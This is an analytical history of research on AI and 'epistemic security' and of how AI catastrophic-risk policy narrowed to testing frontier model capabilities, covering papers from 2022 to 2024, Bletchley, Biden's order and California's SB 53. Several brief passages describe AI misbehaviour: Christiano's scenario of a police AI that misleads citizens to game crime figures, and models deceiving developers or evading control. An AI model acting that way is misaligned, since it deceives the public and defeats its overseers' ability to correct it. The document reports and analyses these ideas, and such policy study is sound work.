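Two papers at an August 2022 conference in Oxford on AI, ethics and society tried to explain how epistemic decline could lead to catastrophe. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) looked for effects that many future generations would feel, and suggested that these should last at least roughly a hundred years. They counted changes in the likelihood of global catastrophe or extinction, and changes that would be very hard to reverse, such as a totalitarian regime that could last almost indefinitely. Epistemic processes were one of their five areas, along with science, cooperation, power and human values, whereas Dafoe's 2018 agenda had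 given the subject no heading of its own.

The survey covers benefits as well as harms. Machine learning had already helped predict the spread of Zika and COVID-19, and better systems might detect an outbreak much earlier. AI monitoring might let a biology laboratory prove to outsiders that it was doing nothing dangerous. AI research assistants might help people make progress on hard questions, including how to align AI.

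The harms include familiar ones from recommendation software and easily made fakes, but Clarke and Whittlestone also worried about persuasion tools that nobody misuses. One of their examples is a *New York Times* chatbot that helped people persuade others to get vaccinated. If every church, party and charity had an equally good tool for its own cause, each might keep its own members but lose the ability to talk to members of other groups, even if all of them meant well. This is a structural risk because one charity giving up its chatbot would change almost nothing.

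Clarke and Whittlestone argued that a loss of trust could lead to catastrophe by making it harder for governments to get people to cooperate. They thought a lack of trust in health advice probably explained much of the reluctance to wear masks and be vaccinated during COVID-19. They imagined a more virulent pandemic in which groups spread disinformation for their own ends, people adopted dangerous practices, and hospitals had even more patients to treat.

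A decade of bad public debate would be terrible, but it isn't obviously a long-term effect in Clarke and Whittlestone's sense. They raise a similar difficulty when they discuss moral progress. Edison brought forward the invention of the light bulb, but someone else would soon have invented it, so the effect of his work may have "washed out" over time. The effects of a decade of bad debate might wash out too. They would last mainly if people made an irreversible decision during that decade, for example about how much control to give AI systems.

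The survey contains a more direct connection between knowledge and loss of control, based on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose that a government automates its police and trains the system to minimise reported crime. At first, actual crime falls. As the system becomes more capable, it also learns to lower the figure by suppressing complaints and misleading citizens. The people in charge see good numbers. If they tried to take back control, reported crime would rise, which would look like a reason to stop. The public's ignorance is both a result of misaligned AI and the reason that nobody corrects it. The scenario does not involve social media, so the disappointing evidence on feeds does not count against it. However, it assumes AI with a considerable ability to deceive.

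The other Oxford paper was *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Benjamin Bucknall of Uppsala University and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut. They wanted to show that AI could raise existential risk without any further breakthroughs. Their diagram of the causes has arrows leading from existing AI to social media, cybersecurity and the relations between states, companies and citizens, and from those to established sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and unaligned AI.

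In the diagram, social media has three onward connections. The first goes to a general risk factor, compromised political decision-making. Recommendation software makes voters more polarised, so they elect politicians who refuse to compromise, and the legislature can't pass laws against any serious danger. The second goes to biological risks, because quarantines and vaccination need a cooperative public. The third goes to environmental risks, because people need to agree that the climate is changing before they can agree on what to do about it.

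Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggested that the diagram allows a crude comparison of AI's effects, since an effect that acts on many sources of risk may matter more than one that acts on a single source. Competition between states ranked highest by this standard, because it bears on five of their six sources. They stressed that such conclusions were speculative and asked for numerical estimates.

The caution was justified, because counting arrows treats them all as equally important. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from climate change at 1 in 1,000. If misinformation raised both by the same proportion, it would add about 33 times as much existential risk through pandemics as through climate change. Choosing which arrows to draw also takes judgement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention nuclear war as a danger that public action can affect, but their description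 of the diagram includes no direct arrow to it from social media. They also deliberately said little about AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI makes things worse overall.

They also report a bolder view, that a collapse of shared truth would itself be an existential catastrophe. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford, had made a similar case in 2019. The collapse would have to be permanent to meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, and it is hard to see what would make it permanent other than a lasting regime that enforced it, in which case the catastrophe would be the regime rather than the collapse itself.

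### Seger's rising threshold

Seger took a different approach in her paper for the 2023 Stanford Existential Risks Conference. She argues that epistemic security should be a priority for people who work on global catastrophic risk, but she doesn't assume that societies are in an especially dire state now or that epistemic threats will get much worse.

It rests instead on what she calls the threshold level of epistemic security, the level a society needs to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. Seger holds that this threshold is rising, so a society can become less able to cope even if its epistemic security stays the same or improves.

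This makes Seger's argument much harder for the sceptics to answer. She could accept their good evidence that most people see little misinformation and that fears of a flood of it in 2024 were exaggerated. She also needs to show only a link to global catastrophes, which is easier than showing one to human extinction.

Seger explains what she means by the level of security through three features, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* lists in its account of the conference. The first is accessibility, meaning that good information exists and people can get hold of it. In her magazine article of December 2022, she wrote that the world is more secure in this respect than it has ever been. Scientists have learned how to eradicate diseases and perhaps how to deflect an asteroid with a rocket, and anyone with a phone can read about it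 the same day.

The second is a safe information environment. An environment is unsafe when falsehoods are mixed in with truths, like a pharmacy in which some bottles have the wrong labels. The third is the recipients' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good information from bad. Seger thinks this is where societies struggle.

The features depend on each other. Gullible people would do fine in a perfectly safe environment, since everything they believed would be true. In an unsafe environment, better access may not help, because it brings more bad information as well as more good. So a society can't necessarily make up for poor judgement by publishing more.

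Low epistemic security can do harm at several stages of a crisis, most obviously during the response, when people who have heard conflicting advice do conflicting things. It can also do harm earlier, when governments need to notice a danger before it arrives. Seger suggests that an adversary could distract them from it, for instance with aggressive messages about nuclear war. An adversary might even do harm without a real crisis, by starting a panic. She considers financial markets particularly vulnerable to this because fear alone can move them.

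A simple model of vaccination shows how security can improve and still be inadequate. If each infected person would infect R others if no one were immune, an outbreak can't take off once a share of 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. Suppose the vaccine works perfectly and the share of people who accept it reflects how well the society handles health information.

| | Each case infects | Share who must accept | Share who do accept | Result |
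|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease | 2 others | 50% | 60% | The vaccine prevents an epidemic |
| Later disease | 5 others | 80% | 70% | An epidemic is possible |

Acceptance rose by ten points between the two diseases, but the society went from ten points above its threshold to ten points below it. Someone who tracked only public attitudes would report an improvement.

A real society has many thresholds, because different crises require different levels of security. If ten possible crises require levels of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, a society at level 60 can handle six of them. If every requirement then rises by 20 while the society improves to 70, it can handle only five. Using many thresholds is more realistic, and it avoids the awkward implication that an improvement is worthless unless it takes the society past a single threshold.

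The argument depends on the claim that the thresholds are rising, and there is a reasonable case for that claim. If more people can make a dangerous pathogen, more people have to understand and follow the safety rules. If a disease or a bank run spreads faster, people have less time to settle an argument about it.

But technology and institutions can lower a threshold too. In September 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. If a larger one threatened the Earth, a few space agencies would have to agree on the facts, but the public would not. Deposit insurance does something similar for banks, because customers whose savings have a government guarantee don't need to work out whether a WhatsApp rumour about their bank is true. A society below its threshold can therefore either improve what people know or arrange things so that less depends on it, and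 the second may often be easier.

The threshold argument also can't establish the "priority" in Seger's title. It gives a reason to think that societies need more epistemic security, but whether this is a priority depends on what another million pounds would achieve, compared with the same money spent on vaccines or nuclear diplomacy. And since there is no scale for measuring epistemic security, nobody knows which countries are below the threshold.

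The conference organisers made the case sound more conventional and more certain than this. In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's account, Trond Arne Undheim says that Seger highlighted "escalating threats", though she writes in her abstract that her argument doesn't need that premise. He also calls epistemic security a "fix all" strategy that might deserve significant investment. But it can't fix everything, because a well-informed society may still have no vaccine, or may fully understand a danger and decide that someone else should pay to prevent it.

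### A long chain

Critics can object that too many things have to go wrong for AI to cause a global catastrophe through bad information. AI has to make information worse, the worse information has to change what people believe, their beliefs have to weaken the response to a crisis, and the weaker response has to turn the crisis into a catastrophe. For existential risk, the catastrophe also has to be permanent. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. At 80% a step it is about 33%, and we can't tell from the evidence which figure is closer.

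One reply is that bad information could lead to catastrophe through many chains of events, such as by worsening a pandemic, a war or an AI accident, and one chain is enough. If ten chains were independent and each had a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%. But these chains aren't independent, because they all begin with the same doubtful steps. If AI doesn't make information much worse, or if the worse information hardly changes what people believe, all ten fail.

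A better reply is that resilience is useful even if nobody can predict what it will be needed for. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare humanity to a tightrope walker. One could study every gust of wind that might knock her off, or give her a balancing pole. They propose that the ability of groups to combine what their members know is such a pole, since governments and scientists need it whatever the danger. Seger's argument has the same advantage because it starts from what societies need to be able to do, and so avoids the first two steps of the chain. But this also removes most of its connection with AI, which becomes one of many reasons to care.

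The comparison assumes that the pole works. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risk, gives some support to the general approach. It faults the field for simplistic models that concentrate on threats, and recommends learning from disaster risk reduction. People who prepare for earthquakes, for instance, spend much of their effort on buildings and emergency services, but they know a good deal about which buildings withstand earthquakes.

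### Crowding and ignorance

Effective altruists usually look for problems that are neglected as well as important, because the first researcher on a subject tends to achieve more than the thousandth. Disinformation didn't look neglected. By 2023, several hundred fact-checking organisations were working on it, along with university centres, government units and teams at the large platforms.

Most of them worked on elections, health or individual false claims, but very few asked whether a country could still make a collective decision in an extreme emergency. Yang and Sandberg also thought that research on catastrophic risk had paid more attention to particular dangers than to how well human groups perform. The neglect of this narrow subject within a crowded field helps the case less than it might seem to, because a specialist in extreme emergencies would still rely on the same platforms and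 data as everyone else, and mostly the same remedies. If those remedies don't work in an ordinary election, they may not work in a plague.

A more serious difficulty was that nobody knew what would help. Yang and Sandberg reviewed two decades of research on collective intelligence and concluded that it does not yet show how to build a good human group. Still, studies have found that small groups do better when their members take roughly equal turns to speak, and that groups with varied knowledge often beat groups of similar people. In one experiment, a prediction market, where people bet on future events, forecast disease rates more accurately than a projection of past trends.

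But the studies disagree about whether people should share their opinions before a group decides, which is the question closest to epistemic security. Discussion can help a group find a better answer or lead everyone to copy the same mistake. The outcome seems to depend on how many people are copying, who is connected to whom, and whether some members refuse to change their minds. Most of this research also concerns teams and estimates, so its findings may not apply to whole countries.

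*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* had made the difficulty worse by warning against narrow fixes. If simple remedies can backfire and nobody understands the complicated ones, a funder may reasonably prefer to buy protective equipment. The usual answer, that ignorance is a reason to pay for research, is fair, but it applies to every poorly understood problem and so doesn't show that this one should come first.

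### Knowledge as a security matter

Using the word "security" risks what political scientists call securitisation, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures the public would normally reject. This is especially dangerous when the issue is speech. In March 2020, for example, Hungary's parliament made spreading falsehoods that hindered the pandemic response punishable by up to five years in prison. Journalists feared that the government would use the law against them.

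In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), Andrew Buzzell reports that some people consider any state action against information within its own country illiberal on its face. He also explains why such action is hard to do well. Hostile campaigns try to spread distrust and division, which a government has to suppress while protecting legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement, and from outside these can look just the same. Liberal democracies also assume that nobody knows in advance which views will turn out to be right, which is a poor basis for deciding what to remove.

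The history of environmental science supports this last point. Yang and Sandberg describe how Clair Patterson, an American geochemist, built a network of people worried about lead pollution, and how a few atmospheric scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. Both groups began as small, stubborn minorities. Conspiracy theorists often fit that description too, so an official who silenced such groups would eventually silence a valid warning.

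Buzzell still supports state action, and largely rejects the charge that it is paternalistic. He wants a less militarised way of thinking about the problem, modelled on environmental policy. He argues that people depend on a shared information environment as they depend on clean water, so the public has an interest in its health, and the state should deal with the sources of pollution before it tries to filter out each pollutant.

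He also gives a practical reason. In October 2023, reports of an Israeli attack on a hospital in Gaza spread around the world within hours. They set off protests and violence and led to the cancellation of a summit before it was clear what had happened. Fact-checks and labels could not have kept up. When evidence began to accumulate, many people distrusted its sources.

Buzzell accepts that dealing with root causes may involve more substantial interference than removing posts. A law about how platforms rank all content is less likely to single out the government's critics than a law about false statements. But a state that can redesign the platforms has a great deal of power, and a later government might use it differently.

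Seger's threshold argument makes the objection more pressing. If the level of security a society needs keeps rising, a government can always say it hasn't done enough yet, and nobody can prove it wrong because nobody can measure the level. *Democratising Risk* warns that the study of existential risk already carries a high "response risk", the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe will themselves do harm. Measures that leave speech alone, such as deposit insurance or a faster police statement, carry much less of this risk.

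These objections helped to shape where funders and governments put their money, but they did not end the theoretical work.

### Accumulative existential risk

The arguments of 2020 to 2023 mostly treated epistemic decline as something that makes a separate catastrophe worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a theory in which several such problems combine. On this "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions build up and interact, and society becomes less and less resilient until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive hypothesis", on which an existential catastrophe from AI comes as an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

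Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have polluted public debate, and people can no longer trust even private messages that seem to come from friends. Governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. After years of disinformation, people will not believe the authorities, so attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

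Epistemic insecurity helps explain why nobody can stop this disaster, though it doesn't start it. A country might get through a long blackout if its news were reliable, or get through unreliable news in an otherwise ordinary year, but the combination could be much worse than the two problems added together. Analyzing each problem separately would miss this interaction.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the hypothesis also requires that the world can't recover, and it largely recovered from COVID-19. Connections can also help with recovery, since a country with working factories can send transformers to a country without electricity. The scenario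 describes a possible route to a global catastrophe fairly well, but the claim that this catastrophe would become existential remains an assertion.

She answers the complaint that such a model is too complex to use by arguing that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring could make it manageable. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. Financial regulators can compare a bank's capital with its possible losses, but public trust in an emergency warning has no equivalent figure. A body responsible for epistemic security would therefore first have to work out what to measure.

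## How catastrophic-risk policy turned to model capabilities, 2021–2023

While Seger, Clarke and Whittlestone were explaining why a society's knowledge matters in a catastrophe, people who make policy on AI catastrophes were turning to what particular models could do. They wanted to know whether a model could break into a power company's network, escape from the company that built it, or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, can at least begin to answer these questions. Nobody had a comparable test for whether a country could still agree on the facts in an emergency.

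### How much the work shrank

Epistemic security was always a small field, so its decline is easy to exaggerate. Six people wrote the 2020 report, and several of them worked mainly on other things.

The clearest sign of decline is that Cambridge, the Turing and Dstl seem never to have published a sequel to their report on epistemic security. Demos published the next long report on the subject in February 2025, more than four years later, and another, by Seger, in January 2026.

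There were also few jobs in epistemic security. GovAI still had a research stream on the subject in 2023, according to *Dr Elizabeth Seger*, a speaker's biography from the British debating festival Battle of Ideas. But Seger, who led that stream, also led two others, on AI democratisation and on sharing models.

Attention to public knowledge grew before it declined. Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 research agenda gave the topic much more room than Dafoe's had in 2018. The most prominent policy paper of 2023 covered it only as persuasive disinformation, one of four examples of a dangerous capability.

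Epistemic security's share of attention probably fell much more than the amount of work on it did, because the wider field grew so quickly in 2023. As a hypothetical example, if 2 of a field's 20 researchers work on a subject and a few years later 3 of 100 do, the subject has gained a researcher but its share has fallen from 10% to 3%. A minister who asks the field for advice is then much less likely to hear about it.

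### Where the researchers went

Dafoe left GovAI in 2021 for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He later told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, that he had already been informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could influence more decisions from inside. He thinks history shows that a lot depends on a few individuals in a crisis and the ideas they bring to it.

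This is a surprising view for a co-author of the article on structural risk, which argued that changing one person's behaviour often changes little. The two views are compatible if very few companies are likely to build the most advanced AI, because their leaders would then be among the rare individuals who make a difference. Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities. Although public debate is no longer part of his job, he is still interested in it, and said in the same interview that recommendation algorithms have profound effects on it.

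Whittlestone also left before the boom. In December 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, announced that she would become its head of AI policy in March 2022. CLTR wanted her to develop recommendations and argue for them in senior government circles. Her survey with Clarke came out after she moved, but GovAI's page *Jess Whittlestone* instead features two 2023 papers, *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*.

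Avin stayed at Cambridge. CSER's *Shahar Avin* lists the 2020 report among his publications, along with work on governing AI through the supply of computing power. He and Dafoe were also authors of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. So by 2023, three of the people who had done most to connect epistemic security with catastrophic risk were working together again, on testing models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed too, and directs a Cambridge programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI. His work focuses on frontier AI and geopolitics, including cooperation with Chinese researchers, according to his profile at the university's Centre for Science and Policy.

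Seger is the most important case because she had led the project. She finished her doctorate in 2022 and joined GovAI, where CSER described her research as an extension of the Cambridge work. But she soon became known for other work, and the publications GovAI features on her page concern open-source models, the meanings of AI democratisation and advice to the White House.

The democratisation paper, which she wrote with Dafoe, Ovadya and two others, began as a complaint about companies that used the word to mean getting more people to use their products. It separates four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading the profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. These can conflict. For example, the public might vote that a model is too dangerous to release, which would make governance more democratic but development less so.

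Seger's other large project was a report on open-sourcing, with about 25 co-authors. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can never withdraw it, so she wanted companies to look for safer ways to get the same benefits when the risks are high. One way was to release progressively larger versions, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and study how people use each.

Filan (2023) interviewed her for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, a week before the Bletchley summit. Asked for the most important open questions in AI governance, she named control of computing power, the sharing of models, and international institutions. She did not name epistemic security, although she was leading GovAI's work on it. She said that following up the open-source report took up most of her life. By February 2024 she had left for Demos, where she returned to epistemic security.

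### The Future Fund

In 2022, it briefly seemed that work on public knowledge might gain a major funder. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and "epistemic institutions" was one of its areas of interest. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion.

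*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported where the fund's first $132 million had gone. The table shows selected areas, with shares calculated from the update's rounded figures.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
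| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8 million | 6% |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2 million | 2% |
| All areas, including those not shown | 262 | $132 million | 100% |

Judging by the examples the fund publicised, even the 6% went mostly to forecasting and surveys of experts. The fund gave $2 million to the Swift Centre, which employs expert forecasters, and invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. Another $250,000 went to a project that surveys academic experts. These may all help well-informed officials become better informed, but they would do little for a family who had stopped believing officials, which is closer to what worried the Cambridge group. The grant that best matched the 2020 report was $500,000 for the Public Editor Project, which used people and machine learning to label misinformation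 and bad reasoning in popular news articles.

The breakdown also suggests that the interest came from outside the fund's staff. Outside grantmakers with their own budgets chose 12 of the 21 grants, and the other 9 came from an open call for applications. None were among the 25 grants, worth about $73 million, that the staff found themselves. However, only one of those 25 seems to have been in AI, so the absence may reflect how the staff worked more than what they valued.

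FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund collapsed with it, which seriously damaged funding for AI safety, according to the commentary on Longterm Wiki's archived copy of the launch announcement, *Announcing the Future Fund*. But AI safety lost more money than work on epistemic institutions did, and it still grew faster than ever in 2023. The bankruptcy therefore can't explain why one subject grew and the other didn't, unless other donors were much less willing to replace the money for epistemic institutions. That is plausible, since AI safety had several other rich supporters.

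### How frontier AI became the subject

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Governments suddenly wanted advice about AI, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered some in July 2023. Its 24 authors included Whittlestone, Avin and Brundage, as well as staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

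Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such models need special regulation because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to stop once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, through theft or open release, to people who ignore the safeguards. They therefore wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to report what they are building, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the most advanced models.

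Their four examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and using deception to evade human control. They thought future models might place false stories in traditional media without human help.

The list therefore still included epistemic harm, but in a much narrower form. Of the four themes in the 2020 report, the disinformation example covers only adversaries, and only those with a very persuasive model. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow systems from their definition of frontier models, which they distinguished from video recommendation software. Their proposed rules therefore did not cover the recommendation algorithms that CSER had blamed for making sources harder to judge, however much harm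 those algorithms did. They also considered only harm through "misuse or accident", the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found inadequate in 2019. They did stress that regulating frontier models should be one part of a wider policy.

The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 left disinformation out of its examples of serious risk. It required companies to report on their most powerful models, which it defined with three such risks: making it much easier for non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Apart from the wider range of weapons, these closely match the other examples in the July list. The order dealt with synthetic media in a separate section, which asked officials to find ways of labelling and detecting it.

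### What Bletchley left to others

Two days later the UK opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, set out two main concerns: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

The introduction mentioned misinformation, bias and mass automation among "wider societal risks". The government said it did not want to minimise these risks, but thought existing international processes and national policies were the best way to address them. It also wanted a small, focused meeting.

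Officials must have known about the problem. A week before the summit, the UK government published a background paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, with a section called "Degradation of the information environment". Much of the section resembled the 2020 report. It explained that people who are saturated with information start to ignore it, whether or not it is true, and that competition for attention rewards those who sacrifice accuracy. It warned that real images might lose their value as evidence and that AI might make public health crises worse, and it called the overall risk "significant". The government accepted much of the argument but decided that the problem should be dealt with elsewhere.

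One of the four roundtables on risk did cover society. The UK government programme listed the roundtable's topics as election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* (2023) also mentions the "erosion of social trust", a phrase that is not in the programme on the government's website.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs, records that participants in the roundtable on society thought known AI posed "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, though future ones might. The two groups used "existential" differently. A democracy can end while everyone in it survives, so a threat to its existence need not be an existential risk in the sense that CSER studies.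 The remedies also differed, since the roundtable on society mainly wanted governments to make better use of existing rules.

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants disagreed about which risks to put first, and several wanted action against election interference. Participating countries also signed a declaration expressing concern that frontier AI might "amplify risks such as disinformation". But the practical agreement, between several governments and leading companies, was that states should help test the next generation of models before release. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute to do so.

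In *The AI Summit was a promising start*, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the consensus as much-needed progress. Others thought the scope was too narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes an earlier objection by Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He called "frontier model" a moving target that let existing models escape regulation.

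### Testing epistemic harm against California's law

California later made a similar choice in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, so its definition of that term determines which dangers they have to consider. AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

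For a risk to count as catastrophic, it must be foreseeable and material, and several other conditions must hold. A frontier model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
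- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Some invented cases show how epistemic harm fares. A court might read the words differently, but the main results seem fairly clear.

| Case | Is there enough harm, from a single incident? | Does the model do one of the three things? | Is it a catastrophic risk? |
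|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad vaccine advice in millions of conversations, and thousands of people die over a winter | Enough harm, but probably not a single incident | No | No |
| A propagandist uses a model to start a rumour that ruins a solvent bank | Possibly | No, because a person directs it and no theft takes place | No |
| An unsupervised AI agent tricks investors out of $2 billion in one scheme | Yes | Yes, theft by false pretence | Yes |
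| A model escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's equipment, killing 60 patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The law does not require a developer to assess the vaccine case, even though that case might kill far more people than the hospital case. A case involving deception meets the definition when the model uses deception to steal money or escape control. The law's list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report, includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but does not include a model deceiving the public.

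Another clause excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. This makes sense for weapons, since a developer shouldn't be liable when its model repeats facts from a library book. But most dangerous rumours are public too, so the clause would probably exclude them when a chatbot repeats them.

Requiring a single incident and a material contribution from a model also makes it hard for any structural risk to qualify, because the law is then aimed at harms that an individual developer could have done something about. California's legislators cited concerns about "malicious uses and malfunctions" in their findings, so the older pair of categories became part of the reasoning behind a law.

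This focus does not necessarily mean that legislators thought other harms were trivial. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". California had tried to deal with election deepfakes in separate laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down one that required large platforms to block some of these deepfakes, because it conflicted with American platforms' legal protection for what their users post.

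### Why policy turned

No participant seems to have announced that they were giving up on epistemic security, so the reasons for its decline have to be inferred from the timing, documents and what people said about their own work.

Judging by the dates, ChatGPT's release probably does not fully explain why researchers changed subject. Dafoe had left GovAI by the end of 2021, and Whittlestone had announced her move. The Cambridge project had gone two years without a sequel when ChatGPT appeared. It depended on a few people with many interests, probably most of all on Seger, who was finishing a doctorate on trust in AI, so it could have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it. Seger told Filan that she had begun in bioethics, moved to AI in healthcare, and drifted into AI governance over a very long PhD, without a background in existential risk.

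The release of ChatGPT explains the sudden demand for advice much better. Seger thought it was great for AI governance because people outside the field began to take the field seriously, and her parents started texting her questions about AI. But this demand could easily have helped epistemic security too. ChatGPT was free and wrote fluent falsehoods, which was an obvious reason to worry about public knowledge, and many people did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its first question was whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from another charity, the Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and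 nuclear war. Something other than ChatGPT has to explain why policy followed the concern about extinction more than the concern about propaganda.

The best candidate explanation for this shift is that a model is much easier to govern than a society and its beliefs. A model has an identifiable developer, and officials can test it, delay its release or refuse it a licence. In an online discussion in January 2023, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the word "accident" leads people to blame someone, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A regulator who accepts that a harm is structural therefore has no particular party to act against.

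What happened to the subject afterwards supports this explanation. Persuasion was the only part of epistemic security that survived in the developers' own safety policies. Models can be better or worse at it, so developers can test it. Insular communities and scarce attention are not model capabilities, and they disappeared from frontier policy. The lack of a usable measure of a society's epistemic security may also reflect how little people cared about it, since a few million pounds might have produced one. But in 2023 ministers wanted something they could announce within months.

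The UK's official reason for narrowing the summit was that others were already dealing with the issue, which was partly true. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. The EU's Digital Services Act had just begun to require the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate. Disinformation also had its own researchers, fact-checkers and conferences. But the British law covered much less than the full range of misinformation. In November 2022 ministers had removed the duties on platforms to deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults. The remaining provisions on false information were mainly a criminal offence for deliberately harmful falsehoods and an advisory committee. None of these arrangements made anyone responsible for whether the country could coordinate in a crisis. This was the Cambridge group's main question, and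 the summit left it to institutions that weren't working on it.

Politics is a stronger explanation in the United States than in Britain. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Critics compared it to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the department suspended it after three weeks. The Pew Research Center found in 2018 that about 40% of both Democrats and Republicans thought the government should restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information. By 2023, 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought so. Officials could win support from both parties much more easily for stopping bioweapons than for countering disinformation.

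Some researchers drew the same lesson. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger, then a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, defended the idea of structural risk. But in the discussion below the post, he urged people to focus on human extinction, because talk of lesser misdeeds "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". His comment shows that someone could care a great deal about structural causes of risk, such as the competition that makes companies careless, and still want to avoid arguments about who is spreading lies.

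This explanation doesn't fully account for the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned disinformation and was signed by China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries. Governments can evidently agree to worry about disinformation while disagreeing about what it covers, though they would have found it much harder to agree on a test for it.

The last explanation is that funders and researchers preferred to work on risks that could lead directly to extinction. The Future Fund gave about six times as much to AI and biological risk together as it gave to epistemic institutions, and Seger stresses that researchers on existential risk need a clear story of how their work will make a difference. She learned in the field to examine causal pathways closely. When she considers whether AI will affect political campaigns, for instance, she starts by assuming that it won't and looks for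 ways that could be wrong. This is a good habit, but claims about slow, many-sided harm usually hold up less well under such scrutiny than claims about a virus.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin argues that structural risks keep getting less attention than misuse and misalignment because people notice simple dangers first. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of coal, but he did not foresee that burning it would change the climate. Justin worries that rogue or misused AI may be like that coal shortage, a problem that is easier to imagine than the structural risks. He also thinks that policy on misuse and misalignment advanced quickly because national security officials and companies shared some interest in it.

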